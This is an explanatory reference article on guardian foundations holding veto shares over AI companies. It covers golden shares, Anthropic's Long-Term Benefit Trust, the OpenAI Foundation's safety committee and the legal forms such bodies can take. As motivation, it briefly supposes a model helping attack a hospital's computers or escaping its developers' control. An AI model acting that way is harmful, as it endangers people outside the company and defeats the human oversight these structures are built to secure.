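# Guardian foundations with veto shares over what an AI company builds and sells

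## What a guardian foundation with a veto share is

A guardian foundation is a lasting body with a stated purpose and no claim on a company's profits. It holds one special share in that company, called a veto share or golden share, and the company may not take certain listed actions without the foundation's consent. Governments and a few mission-driven businesses have used such shares since the 1980s, mostly to stop takeovers. At an AI company, the list could also cover building more capable systems and taking them into new markets.

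Suppose the managers of an AI company want to train a model much stronger than any they have built. The board has approved the budget, and investors are keen because a rival is about to release something similar. At most companies, training would then begin. But this company's charter, its founding legal document, makes training beyond a set level a reserved matter, meaning an action the company may not take without the guardian's approval. The guardian is an outside foundation whose trustees own no shares and will earn nothing from the model. The trustees have asked for the results of safety tests on the previous model and are still reading them. The company has no authority to begin training until they agree.

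### Who decides in an ordinary company

Without that clause in the charter, nobody outside the company would have a say in the training run, and few people inside it would. Shareholders supply capital and elect a board of directors, but they have no right to manage the company directly, according to the company-law text on Open Casebook. The board sets strategy and appoints the executives, who run the business from day to day. In Delaware, the American state where most large companies register, shareholders vote on some major transactions and leave the rest to the directors, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Courts there will not second-guess a decision that directors took carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it later proves unwise. That protection clearly covers a decision to train a stronger model.

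A company's charter can change what its board controls. Section 141(a) of Delaware's company law, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts the board in charge of the business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is Delaware's name for the charter. A veto share depends on that exception. Because the charter binds both directors and shareholders, a veto written there is more secure than a board policy, which the board can later drop.

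The other building block is the separation of votes from money. An ordinary share carries a vote and economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale. Delaware law lets a company issue classes of shares that carry one without the other. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) gives the example of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, which in 2017 sold the public shares with no votes and left control with its two founders. Unequal classes have since become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class. Founders usually use this structure to keep the votes for themselves, but a guardian's share uses it to give power to somebody who gets none of the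 money.

Many companies that want a purpose beyond profit also register as public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The difference is clearest in a sale. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price they can reasonably get for shareholders. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Nathan Cook, held that this rule does not govern public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh more than price. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the case, in which Cook dismissed a suit by existing shareholders of MPower, a lender to international students that had accepted a rescue on terms very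 hard on them.

The public benefit corporation form lets directors put a purpose ahead of money but does not require them to. As Thomas points out, they must consider the public benefit but need not give it priority. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people whom the company affects, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less) may sue over how directors weigh the public benefit against other interests. Cooley adds that since 2020 shareholders have no longer needed a supermajority to give up the status. Someone who fears that a company will drift from its purpose therefore has reason to want a further safeguard.

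### Where the veto share comes from

Britain made the golden share familiar when it sold off state companies in the 1980s. Ministers wanted private owners but did not want foreign bidders to take over the companies immediately. Jaguar, the car maker, went private in August 1984 with a rule in its articles of association (the British counterpart of a charter) that no shareholder could hold more than 15%. The trade secretary kept a special share with the right to veto any change to that rule, according to Peter Morrison's answer to Parliament in Hansard (1986), the official record of debates. Hansard's *Golden Shares* (1987) lists twelve companies in which the government held special shares by the end of 1987, including British Gas, British Telecom and Rolls-Royce.

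Many of these shares were temporary. Jaguar's was due to lapse at the end of 1990, on the theory that the company needed protection only in its first years. By 2000 the government's special shares in British Telecom, British Steel, National Grid and all ten privatised water companies had expired or been redeemed, according to Hansard (2000).

A private version appeared in the same year as Jaguar's. The newspaper groups that owned the news agency Reuters decided in 1984 to list it on the stock market, but they feared that one buyer would take control of the news. They created a separate company to hold a "Founders Share", with power to enforce a 15% limit on any one shareholding and to veto certain changes to the agency's constitution. Its trustees refused to relax the limit when bidders later tested it, according to Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2017). The company still exists and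 appointed a new chairman in January 2026 (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

The idea then spread to smaller businesses through steward-ownership, a movement that wants companies to be controlled by "stewards", people close to the work, instead of outside investors. Its supporters often cite Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, which had a strong social mission and went public in 2015. Two years later, as investors complained of slow sales growth, the board fired the chief executive, and the company disbanded the team responsible for the mission. Thomas records that the share price had since risen by more than 2,100%. Because investors gained so much from the change, a mission that depends on their restraint looks fragile.

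The Purpose Foundation's *Steward-Ownership* describes the steward-ownership movement's veto-share model. Stewards hold 99% of the votes and no economic rights. An independent non-profit holds the other 1%, with a right to veto changes to the articles and any action that affects the principles of steward-ownership. Investors may receive a limited financial return. The non-profit's 1% is too small to decide an ordinary ballot against the stewards, so its power to block decisions comes entirely from the articles, which require its consent for certain acts. Ecosia, a German search engine that funds tree planting, works this way. The Purpose Foundation holds its veto share and, according to the Dutch bank Triodos, can block the sale of control to outsiders and the use of profits for anything except fighting deforestation.

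The American variant drops the 1% and gives the golden share no ordinary vote. Thomas found only two American companies using it in 2022, a clothing manufacturer called Ziel and an art business called Creative Action Network. At both, the holder of the golden share can veto a sale or liquidation, a change to the company's stated public benefit, or changes to the rights of each class of shares. Thomas thought each feature was legal in Delaware, though some needed adjustment, but no court had tested the whole model.

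### Choosing directors, blocking an action, being told

Discussions of guardians often confuse three different powers, and the legal terms add to the confusion. In venture capital, "protective provisions" typically bar a company from taking extraordinary steps without investors' approval. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the same phrase for rights it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes these as rights to receive notice of certain actions, whereas a reader who knew the phrase from venture capital would assume a veto.

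If the invented company's foundation had only the power to choose directors, say four out of seven, it could fill those seats with people who take its purpose seriously. They would influence everything the board handles, from budgets to the choice of chief executive. But the directors, not the foundation, would decide whether to go ahead with the training run. They would owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, hear mostly from management, and might conclude in good faith that the run should proceed. The foundation could replace them if it disagreed, but by then the model might be half trained.

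A foundation with only a veto is in nearly the opposite position. Even if all seven directors and every shareholder vote for the run, it cannot lawfully start without the foundation's consent. But the foundation has no power over anything outside the list of reserved matters. It cannot dismiss a reckless chief executive, order more spending on safety, or tell the company what to build instead. If managers find a way to make the existing model much stronger without doing anything on the list, the foundation cannot veto it.

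A right to be informed means the foundation learns of the training run in advance, perhaps by some weeks. A right to be consulted also lets it give the board its view before the board decides. Under either right, the company can still start training if the foundation objects. These rights are weak on their own, but they matter because a foundation that learns of a plan only after the event can't use its other powers in time.

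Real arrangements mix these powers. At Thomson Reuters, trustees can use the Founders Share to outvote a hostile shareholder who crosses a set threshold. They cannot choose the editor-in-chief, but a separate contract lets them consult the board before it appoints or removes one. The contract also requires the company to keep them informed of material matters that bear on its principles. Anthropic's trust relies instead on its power to appoint directors. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's single share carries no economic rights but now elects a majority of the board.

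Investors with enough bargaining power ask for both board control and vetoes. The investors who rescued MPower obtained seven board seats, which gave them a majority, and the right to veto new shares, new debt, mergers, charter changes, the hiring and firing of managers, and a bankruptcy filing. A guardian foundation holds the same kind of veto, which is common for investors but unusual for a holder that has put in no money.

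### Why an AI company might want one, and why it might not

The argument for a guardian starts with the harm a powerful model could do. In its filing to go public, Anthropic itself warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, or escapes its developers' control, most of the damage falls on people who never bought a share or signed a contract. They have no vote in the company and, under the Delaware rules, no standing to complain that directors gave them too little weight. The directors face steady pressure to release because a rival is close behind, the computers are expensive, and each month of delay costs revenue. A guardian with no share in that revenue can delay a release without losing money.

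The same detachment worries critics, because nobody elected the trustees. If they refuse a model that would have been safe and useful, they lose nothing, while investors, employees and would-be users lose out. Popular AI (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's share structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a few people. Even an elected minister could find the role awkward. Nicholas Ridley, the British trade secretary, told Parliament in December 1989 that he did not much like special shares because they could force the holder to make a choice that looked partial (Hansard, 1989).

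### From guarding ownership to guarding products

Ridley had just faced such a choice. That October, with larger car makers interested in buying Jaguar, he announced that he would let shareholders lift the 15% limit a year early. Doug Hoyle, an opposition member, protested that the government had thrown away its control over whether research and development stayed in Britain. Ridley replied that the golden share had never let any government control the location of plants, research and development or new models, and that using it for such ends would have been quite wrong (Hansard, 1989).

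His answer holds for nearly all the veto shares described above. They protect a company's ownership, its voting rights and the purpose stated in its charter. Ecosia's also covers the use of profits, but not what the company makes. The Reuters trustees expect to hear about expansion into new areas of business, but the Founders Share gives them no veto over it. One of the principles they uphold commits the company to spare no effort in expanding its services.

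A guardian for an AI company would need a veto over capability expansion and market entry, which these shares do not cover. Capability expansion means training, improving or internally using an AI system beyond the level last approved. Market entry means offering a system to a new class of customer, use, sector or country, or releasing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. Extending the veto to these decisions is less tested, and it is harder than adding two items to the list of reserved matters.

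The sale of a company is hard to miss, since it involves a buyer, a price and a contract. Sales are also rare, so trustees who guard only against a sale may wait years between decisions. An AI developer starts training runs all the time, and nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists. An engineer can also open a new market by changing a setting. Trustees whose veto covers model capability could face several decisions a year, each based largely on measurements made by the company that wants their consent.

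## The nearest existing examples: Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, both resemble a guardian, but neither holds a veto share. The trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits, but its main power is to choose directors. The foundation also chooses directors, and one of its committees can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. But it held 26% of OpenAI's equity after the company restructured in October 2025, so holding back a product can cost the foundation money.

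For three years outsiders had to guess at much of the trust's design. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pieced together what the charter revealed and asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and its rules undisclosed. On October 26, Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. It attached its charter, the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders, according to the exhibit list reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The shares began trading on November 19.

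### How the trust came to choose most of the board

In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would choose a small part of the board at first and a majority later. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by advisers who worked on the design, says Anthropic regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment". At that time, the trust held a small number of Class T shares, which carried the power to appoint directors and a very small financial claim.

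In the first half of 2024 the trust elected one of five directors and was due to elect a second that July, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic merged every thousand Class T shares into one, which left the trust with a single share that has no expiry date.

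The trust did not always have the board majority it was entitled to elect. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and by October 7 the trustees had not replaced him. loops lists the six remaining directors. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. Holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. So for several months the trust's directors made up only half the board, and the charter then in force let Dario Amodei, one of the founders, break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. A guardian that acts by appointing directors has to keep its seats filled, and the trustees were slow to do so even as the company prepared for its listing.

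The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. When Anthropic filed, the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the filing. Turnover has been quick. The trust announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined (Anthropic, 2026), but he was not among the four in October.

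Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have, but none of the four trustees comes from that field. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' lack of a background in AI safety matters less for choosing directors than it would for judging whether a particular model is safe to build.

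### What each class of share controls

Anthropic now has five classes of share. The public bought Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N has the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one, and belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry votes but no economic rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds the only Class F share, and employees other than the founders receive Class E.

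The trust's Class T share lets it elect and remove four directors but gives it no vote on other shareholder matters. On those matters, and in electing the other three directors, the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. A founders' candidate would therefore win even if every public shareholder voted against them. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' voting power. It warns buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement.

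The founders have to act together to use that power. If a majority of them cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, as Popular AI explains. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, Lichtenberg reports. After that, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors in a single year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered boards, which were once a popular defence against takeovers. The trust's share has no such end date, so its weight in the company will grow when the founders leave.

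Amazon and Google have almost no votes, though by Zinner's figures they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing. In the discussion under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one participant had argued that such investors must have more power than the trust over a serious pause, since otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that they might think a pause unlikely. The share terms now rule out control by vote, but the first participant could still be partly right because of the investors' contracts. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and a company that stops releasing models for half a year may miss them. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

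### The seat that needs a second approval

The trust has a four-to-three majority on the board, but one of its four seats is less secure than the others. Zinner and Sharma (2026) note in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that filling this seat takes an additional approval. That approval appears to come from employees, since the board's nominating committee can send the trust's choice to them for a vote.

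Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and KSL reports that it used the exemption to appoint Amodei. The trust's power over the board thus allowed a founder to help decide whether the trust's candidate must face the employees.

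Suppose the trustees nominate a director who wants much slower releases, the committee calls a vote, and the employees reject the nominee. The trustees can presumably nominate somebody else. Until they find someone the employees accept, the board has three of the trustees' directors and three elected through the founders' share. If Anthropic kept the tie-breaking rule from its earlier charter, the chief executive would break every tie between the two sides. The trust would still have a great deal of influence, but it could no longer win a vote to halt a project.

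Such a check protects the company from trustees who pick an unsuitable director, and employees know more about the work than most outsiders do. But the company also pays employees, and a delay the trust wants may cost them money. Their Class E shares have no economic rights of their own, and an employee who leaves for a competitor loses them, as Rijo reports. The voters for this seat are therefore mostly people who have stayed with Anthropic and whose livelihoods depend on it.

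### What the trustees can do about a model

The invented company from the start of this reference could not train its new model until the guardian agreed. At Anthropic, managers and the board would make that decision, and the trustees would have no vote. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The company decides on development and release case by case. Before each release, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell in October 2026, helps oversee this work.

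The trustees do have a right to advance notice of some events. Under the charter that loops analysed, the company had to notify them before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The first trigger depends on what a model can do, which is unusual in a corporate charter. But it applies to transfers to somebody else, so it would not cover a training run inside the company, and the trust was entitled only to notice.

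If the trustees learned of the training run and objected, they could only persuade or replace the directors they had elected. To replace them, the trustees would have to dismiss experienced people over one decision, find successors willing to join the board during the dispute, and, for one seat, possibly win the staff's support.

Bilanz wrote that the trust has authority to fill the board and block important decisions. The filed terms support the first claim. The second is only loosely true, because the trust has to block decisions through directors, with one exception described in the next part. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, found the position unclear even after the filing. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had seen no explicit rule sending the decision on a dangerous model to the board.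 He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### The one approval that resembles a capability veto

The exception is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for assessing and limiting the dangers of its models as they grow more capable. Under the policy, the company writes up its assessment in a Risk Report. In most cases the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release. According to Sharma, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report as well if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to risks that other developers' systems pose anyway.

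This gives the trustees a decision of their own, which they lack elsewhere. The board cannot approve such a report on their behalf, even though the trustees elected most of its members. The rule covers development as well as release, so it can apply to a training run. It also covers the situation in which a company is most likely to talk itself into something dangerous, when it is in a race and can argue that a rival will do the same thing next month. If each developer accepts that argument, all of them go ahead with work that none of them thinks is safe.

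The trust's power to approve reports is limited because it depends on the reasoning in the report, not on the model's capability. Suppose managers concede that a model could help an attacker but argue that a rival's model already does. That report needs the trust's approval. If they instead argue that their safeguards reduce the same model's risk to an acceptable level, and mention rivals only in passing, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves. The model is equally capable in both cases, and equally dangerous if the safeguards are weaker than managers believe. Since the company writes the report, managers who want to avoid the trustees have a reason to prefer the second argument. Somebody must also judge when a report relies "heavily" on rivals, and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

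The rule is in Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company wrote and can rewrite, rather than in its charter. Under earlier practice, Anthropic consulted the trust about changes, but the board gave final approval. The trust's directors form a majority of that board, which offers some protection, but they are not the trustees and may disagree with them. A reserved matter in the charter would also carry more legal force, because a company that breaks its charter exceeds its powers, while one that departs from a voluntary policy mostly risks embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it misled investors.

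Anthropic once used a mechanism closer to a list of reserved matters, though it served investors. Earlier versions of the charter, loops notes, required certain actions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. A separate, confidential agreement listed the actions. A bare majority is 60% of a five-member board and 57% of a seven-member one, so the trust's directors, with only a bare majority, would have needed one more director to approve those actions. Anthropic has since dropped the clause, but it shows that the company and its investors could write an approval requirement when they wanted one.

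### Who can enforce the trust agreement

If trustees neglected their duties, or the company ignored the agreement, someone would have to go to court. The filed agreement gives that right to the trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the founders' Class F share. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can also sue, but only if an investor or group has held at least 10% of the votes attached to "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year and keeps that much until the lawsuit ends. The count excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that belong to the trustees.

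Few investors could meet this test. Anthropic placed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, in a fund for public benefit, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. If half are Class A, a tenth of that class would be about 850 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. Anyone who bought in the November 2026 listing could not qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but they hold Class N shares, which have no general vote and so probably don't count toward the test.

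Delaware sets a far lower bar for suing the directors of a listed public benefit corporation over how they weigh the public benefit. The required stake is never more than $2 million worth of shares. A moderately wealthy investor could therefore sue Anthropic's directors for giving too little weight to safety, but could not make the trustees follow their own agreement.

That leaves the right to enforce the agreement mostly with insiders, so the design protects the company from an overactive trust better than it protects the public from a passive one. If trustees blocked something they had no right to block, the company and the founders would have good reason to sue. If trustees approved whatever management wanted, only the trustees, that same management and the founders could complain. The people whom a dangerous model might hurt have no right to enforce the agreement at all.

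### Who can change or end the trust

From the start, Anthropic wanted shareholders to have a remedy if the trust failed. In a 2023 account, its advisers describe a supermajority of shareholders as a safeguard for investors against the trustees. They say the required supermajority would rise over time because the company would gain experience with the trust and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

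An early version of the charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set the threshold at 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. The alternative was a set of separate votes by different groups of shareholders, including half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Readers were puzzled by how this clause fitted with the rest of the charter. AI Lab Watch thought that, on a literal reading, the Class T stock would last forever unless the trust chose to give it up, and called that reading crazy. loops reached a similar view of the September 2026 charter, which allowed the Class T share to turn into an ordinary one only if both the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement.

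When shareholders voted in proportion to their holdings, investors could in theory reach 85% by joining forces, though this was hard and any group with more than 15% could block it. The founders now cast 50.1% of the general vote, so no supermajority of that vote is possible without them, and all the public shareholders together cannot pass an ordinary resolution against them. Whatever the exact threshold, outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves. This makes the trust more independent of investors, but it also means the trust depends most on the founders' restraint.

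Mowshowitz goes further, concluding from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold Class F and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If he is right, the trust can direct the board only while either the founders or most of the staff allow it.

Several of the filed terms fit this reading. The founders hold a majority of the general vote. Anthropic created Class E for employees at the listing and gave it a vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. A vote reserved for staff makes sense as a second required consent, so that the founders cannot alter the trust alone. Stokel-Walker found that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. On the one seat that may go to an employee vote, a committee that includes a founder, together with a majority of the staff,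 can already defeat the trust's choice.

Other terms count against the broadest version of Mowshowitz's claim. The founders and employees cannot elect or dismiss the trust's other three directors, because that right belongs to the Class T share. They cannot reverse a decision when the trust's directors win a board vote. They also cannot easily amend the charter without the board, because in Delaware the directors normally have to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the directors. The claim is therefore most plausible when applied to how the trust could be changed or ended, and too strong when applied to who wins an ordinary disagreement.

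How much this override weakens the trust depends on whether the founders and employees would want to use it, and on how large a majority of employees it takes. The two groups might act together, as events at OpenAI suggest. When its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a staff revolt helped to bring him back within days. Many Anthropic employees joined because of the company's stated concern with safety, and they may be harder to turn against a body that exists to protect it. But a dispute over a halted model would come when the company's money and standing were most at risk, which could make employees more willing to use the override.

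Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to a holder who does not share the company's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A guardian's founders must also decide whether its structure can be changed. If nobody can change it, the company may be stuck with bad trustees, but any way of changing it also gives the people it restrains a way to remove those restraints.

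### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and placed its commercial work in a company that the non-profit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation. According to Stokel-Walker, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove every director of the company under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general. That is more than Anthropic's trust can do, since the founders' share fills three of Anthropic's seven board seats.

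California's attorney general was involved because state attorneys general in America supervise charities, and a charity's assets were at stake. OpenAI needed California not to object to the restructuring, and the memorandum records the conditions. Delaware's attorney general reviewed it separately. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit taxation, thinks the result is much stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have given out grants and had little control over the business.

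The OpenAI foundation's complete power over appointments to the company's board is worth less because many of the foundation's directors also sit on that board. If the board approves a risky release, the foundation's remedy is to replace the board, which may require the foundation's directors to dismiss themselves and one another. They will also have heard management's case at length, and may have voted for it, before they consider it on the foundation's behalf. Anthropic's trustees sit on a body separate from the company's board, so they at least won't have already decided a dispute when it reaches them.

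The foundation's 26% stake also gives it a reason to favor profit, because stopping a profitable product makes its endowment smaller. The directors do not own the stake personally, and the money is meant for charitable work, but they can convince themselves that the profits would have done more good. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". By the definition used here, a body with such a stake is not a guardian, however much power it has.

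Two members of the foundation's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not directors of the company. Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. He was a trustee of Anthropic's trust until April 2024, and is one of the few people to have served on both the trust and the foundation's board. An observer hears about plans while the company's directors are still discussing them, so the foundation gets early warning without relying on management to provide it. However, Kolter and Christiano cannot outvote the foundation board members who are also company directors.

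### The committee that can halt a release

Kolter's committee, which belongs to the foundation rather than the company, has the power that comes closest to a veto over products at either company. The memorandum gives it explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, including a halt to a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act because it judges a rule too weak, without having to prove that managers broke it.

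OpenAI can ordinarily release a model without the committee's consent, though the committee can step in to stop it. Under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

A veto share would reverse this. Suppose the committee receives a long set of test results a week before a launch date the company has already announced, and its members disagree about them. At OpenAI, the launch would go ahead unless they settled the disagreement in time to order the company to halt. With a veto share, the launch would wait until the committee agreed to it.

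The committee's express power to stop a model applies to its release. A company can train a much stronger system and use it internally without releasing anything. The power therefore covers much of market entry but leaves out most capability expansion, unless the committee's authority over safety procedures extends to training. Anthropic's Risk Report rule, by contrast, covers development as well as release, but only when managers rely on one particular argument.

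Anthropic can amend its scaling policy through its own board. OpenAI gave its commitment to an attorney general, who has the standing to insist on it and does not work for the company, so the committee's authority is harder to withdraw quietly. That authority still depends on the attorney general paying attention and being willing to act, and elections bring new attorneys general with other priorities. Outsiders can't easily check how either arrangement works in practice. Aprill noted that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when the law does not require it to publish much.

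### The two bodies compared

The table compares the two arrangements as they stood after Anthropic's listing. The entries on notice and on changing the trust are based partly on the charter Anthropic had shortly before the listing.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim on profits** | None | 26% of the equity at the 2025 restructuring |
| **Power to appoint** | Elects and removes four of seven directors; one seat needs a further approval | Appoints and removes every director |
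| **Power to veto** | None over models in the charter; under the scaling policy, must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals | Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release |
| **Right to be informed** | Advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model | Shared directors; Christiano observes the company's board without a vote |
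| **Who can override it** | The board can change the scaling policy; employees may reject one of the trust's directors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | Probably the foundation's own board, in the case of its committee |
| **Who can enforce it** | The trustees, Anthropic, the founders' company, and outside holders of 10% of the relevant votes for a year | California's attorney general, under the memorandum |

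## Choosing and founding the legal body that holds the share

Insiders police Anthropic's trust while an attorney general polices OpenAI's foundation, largely because the two have different legal forms. The foundation is a charity. The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and the document that creates such a trust can limit who may sue. Founders of other guardians must also choose a form, usually long before any dispute arises.

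### Five legal forms

In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust document directs. Most trusts benefit named people, but a purpose trust serves a stated aim. A nonprofit corporation is a company without shareholders. The Dutch *stichting* and the Swiss foundation are legal persons that consist of a purpose, assets and a board. The Danish enterprise foundation is similar but runs or controls a business, as the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations do.

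| Form | Who owns it | Who supervises it | How long it may last | Who can act if it neglects its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delaware purpose trust** | Nobody; the trustees hold legal title to its property | No regulator; the Court of Chancery, when someone petitions | Forever, if it holds shares and not land | An enforcer whom the trust document names or the court appoints |
| **US nonprofit corporation** | Nobody | The state attorney general, if its purpose is charitable | Indefinitely | The attorney general, its own directors, and its members if it has any |
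| **Dutch stichting** | Nobody | No routine supervisor; the public prosecutor can investigate | Indefinitely | The prosecutor or an interested party can ask a court to remove directors |
| **Swiss foundation** | Nobody | A federal or cantonal authority | Indefinitely | The authority; people with a sufficient interest can complain to it |
| **Danish enterprise foundation** | Nobody | The Danish Business Authority | Indefinitely | Mainly the authority, which can remove directors |

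Nobody owns these bodies, so no investor can buy one to gain control of the veto share. But this also means a guardian has no owners to complain if its directors stop doing their job, as an ordinary company does, so the law has to give someone else that role.

English common law generally refuses to uphold a non-charitable trust without beneficiaries, because nobody could hold the trustees to their duty. Delaware removed that obstacle by statute. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, approved in August 2025, contains the current rules, which also apply to older trusts. The trust document can name an "enforcer", who may sue if the trustees depart from the trust's purpose. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one, but anyone asking it to do so normally needs an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest".

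That condition is a problem for a guardian against dangerous AI, because its purpose is almost entirely to serve the general public. A hospital worried about cyberattacks might struggle to show that its concern differs from everyone else's. The trust document may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce it. If the company's lawyers write the document and give the company that right, the trustees will answer only to the company they are meant to restrain. A founder who uses this form should name an outside enforcer, perhaps a university institute with a paid duty to read the trustees' decisions, and should leave others free to sue if the institute does nothing.

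The European forms differ mainly in how closely a public authority supervises them. Swiss and Danish foundations have a permanent supervisor, whereas a Dutch foundation usually comes under review only when someone goes to court. A supervisor that reads annual accounts will probably notice missing money sooner than a badly reasoned approval of an AI model.

The Danish form also fits a veto share poorly. Koele's *Stewardship Ownership Foundation* groups Danish foundations with those that own a company's voting shares outright, and treats the veto share as a lighter model. A foundation whose only business asset is one veto share might not count as an enterprise foundation.

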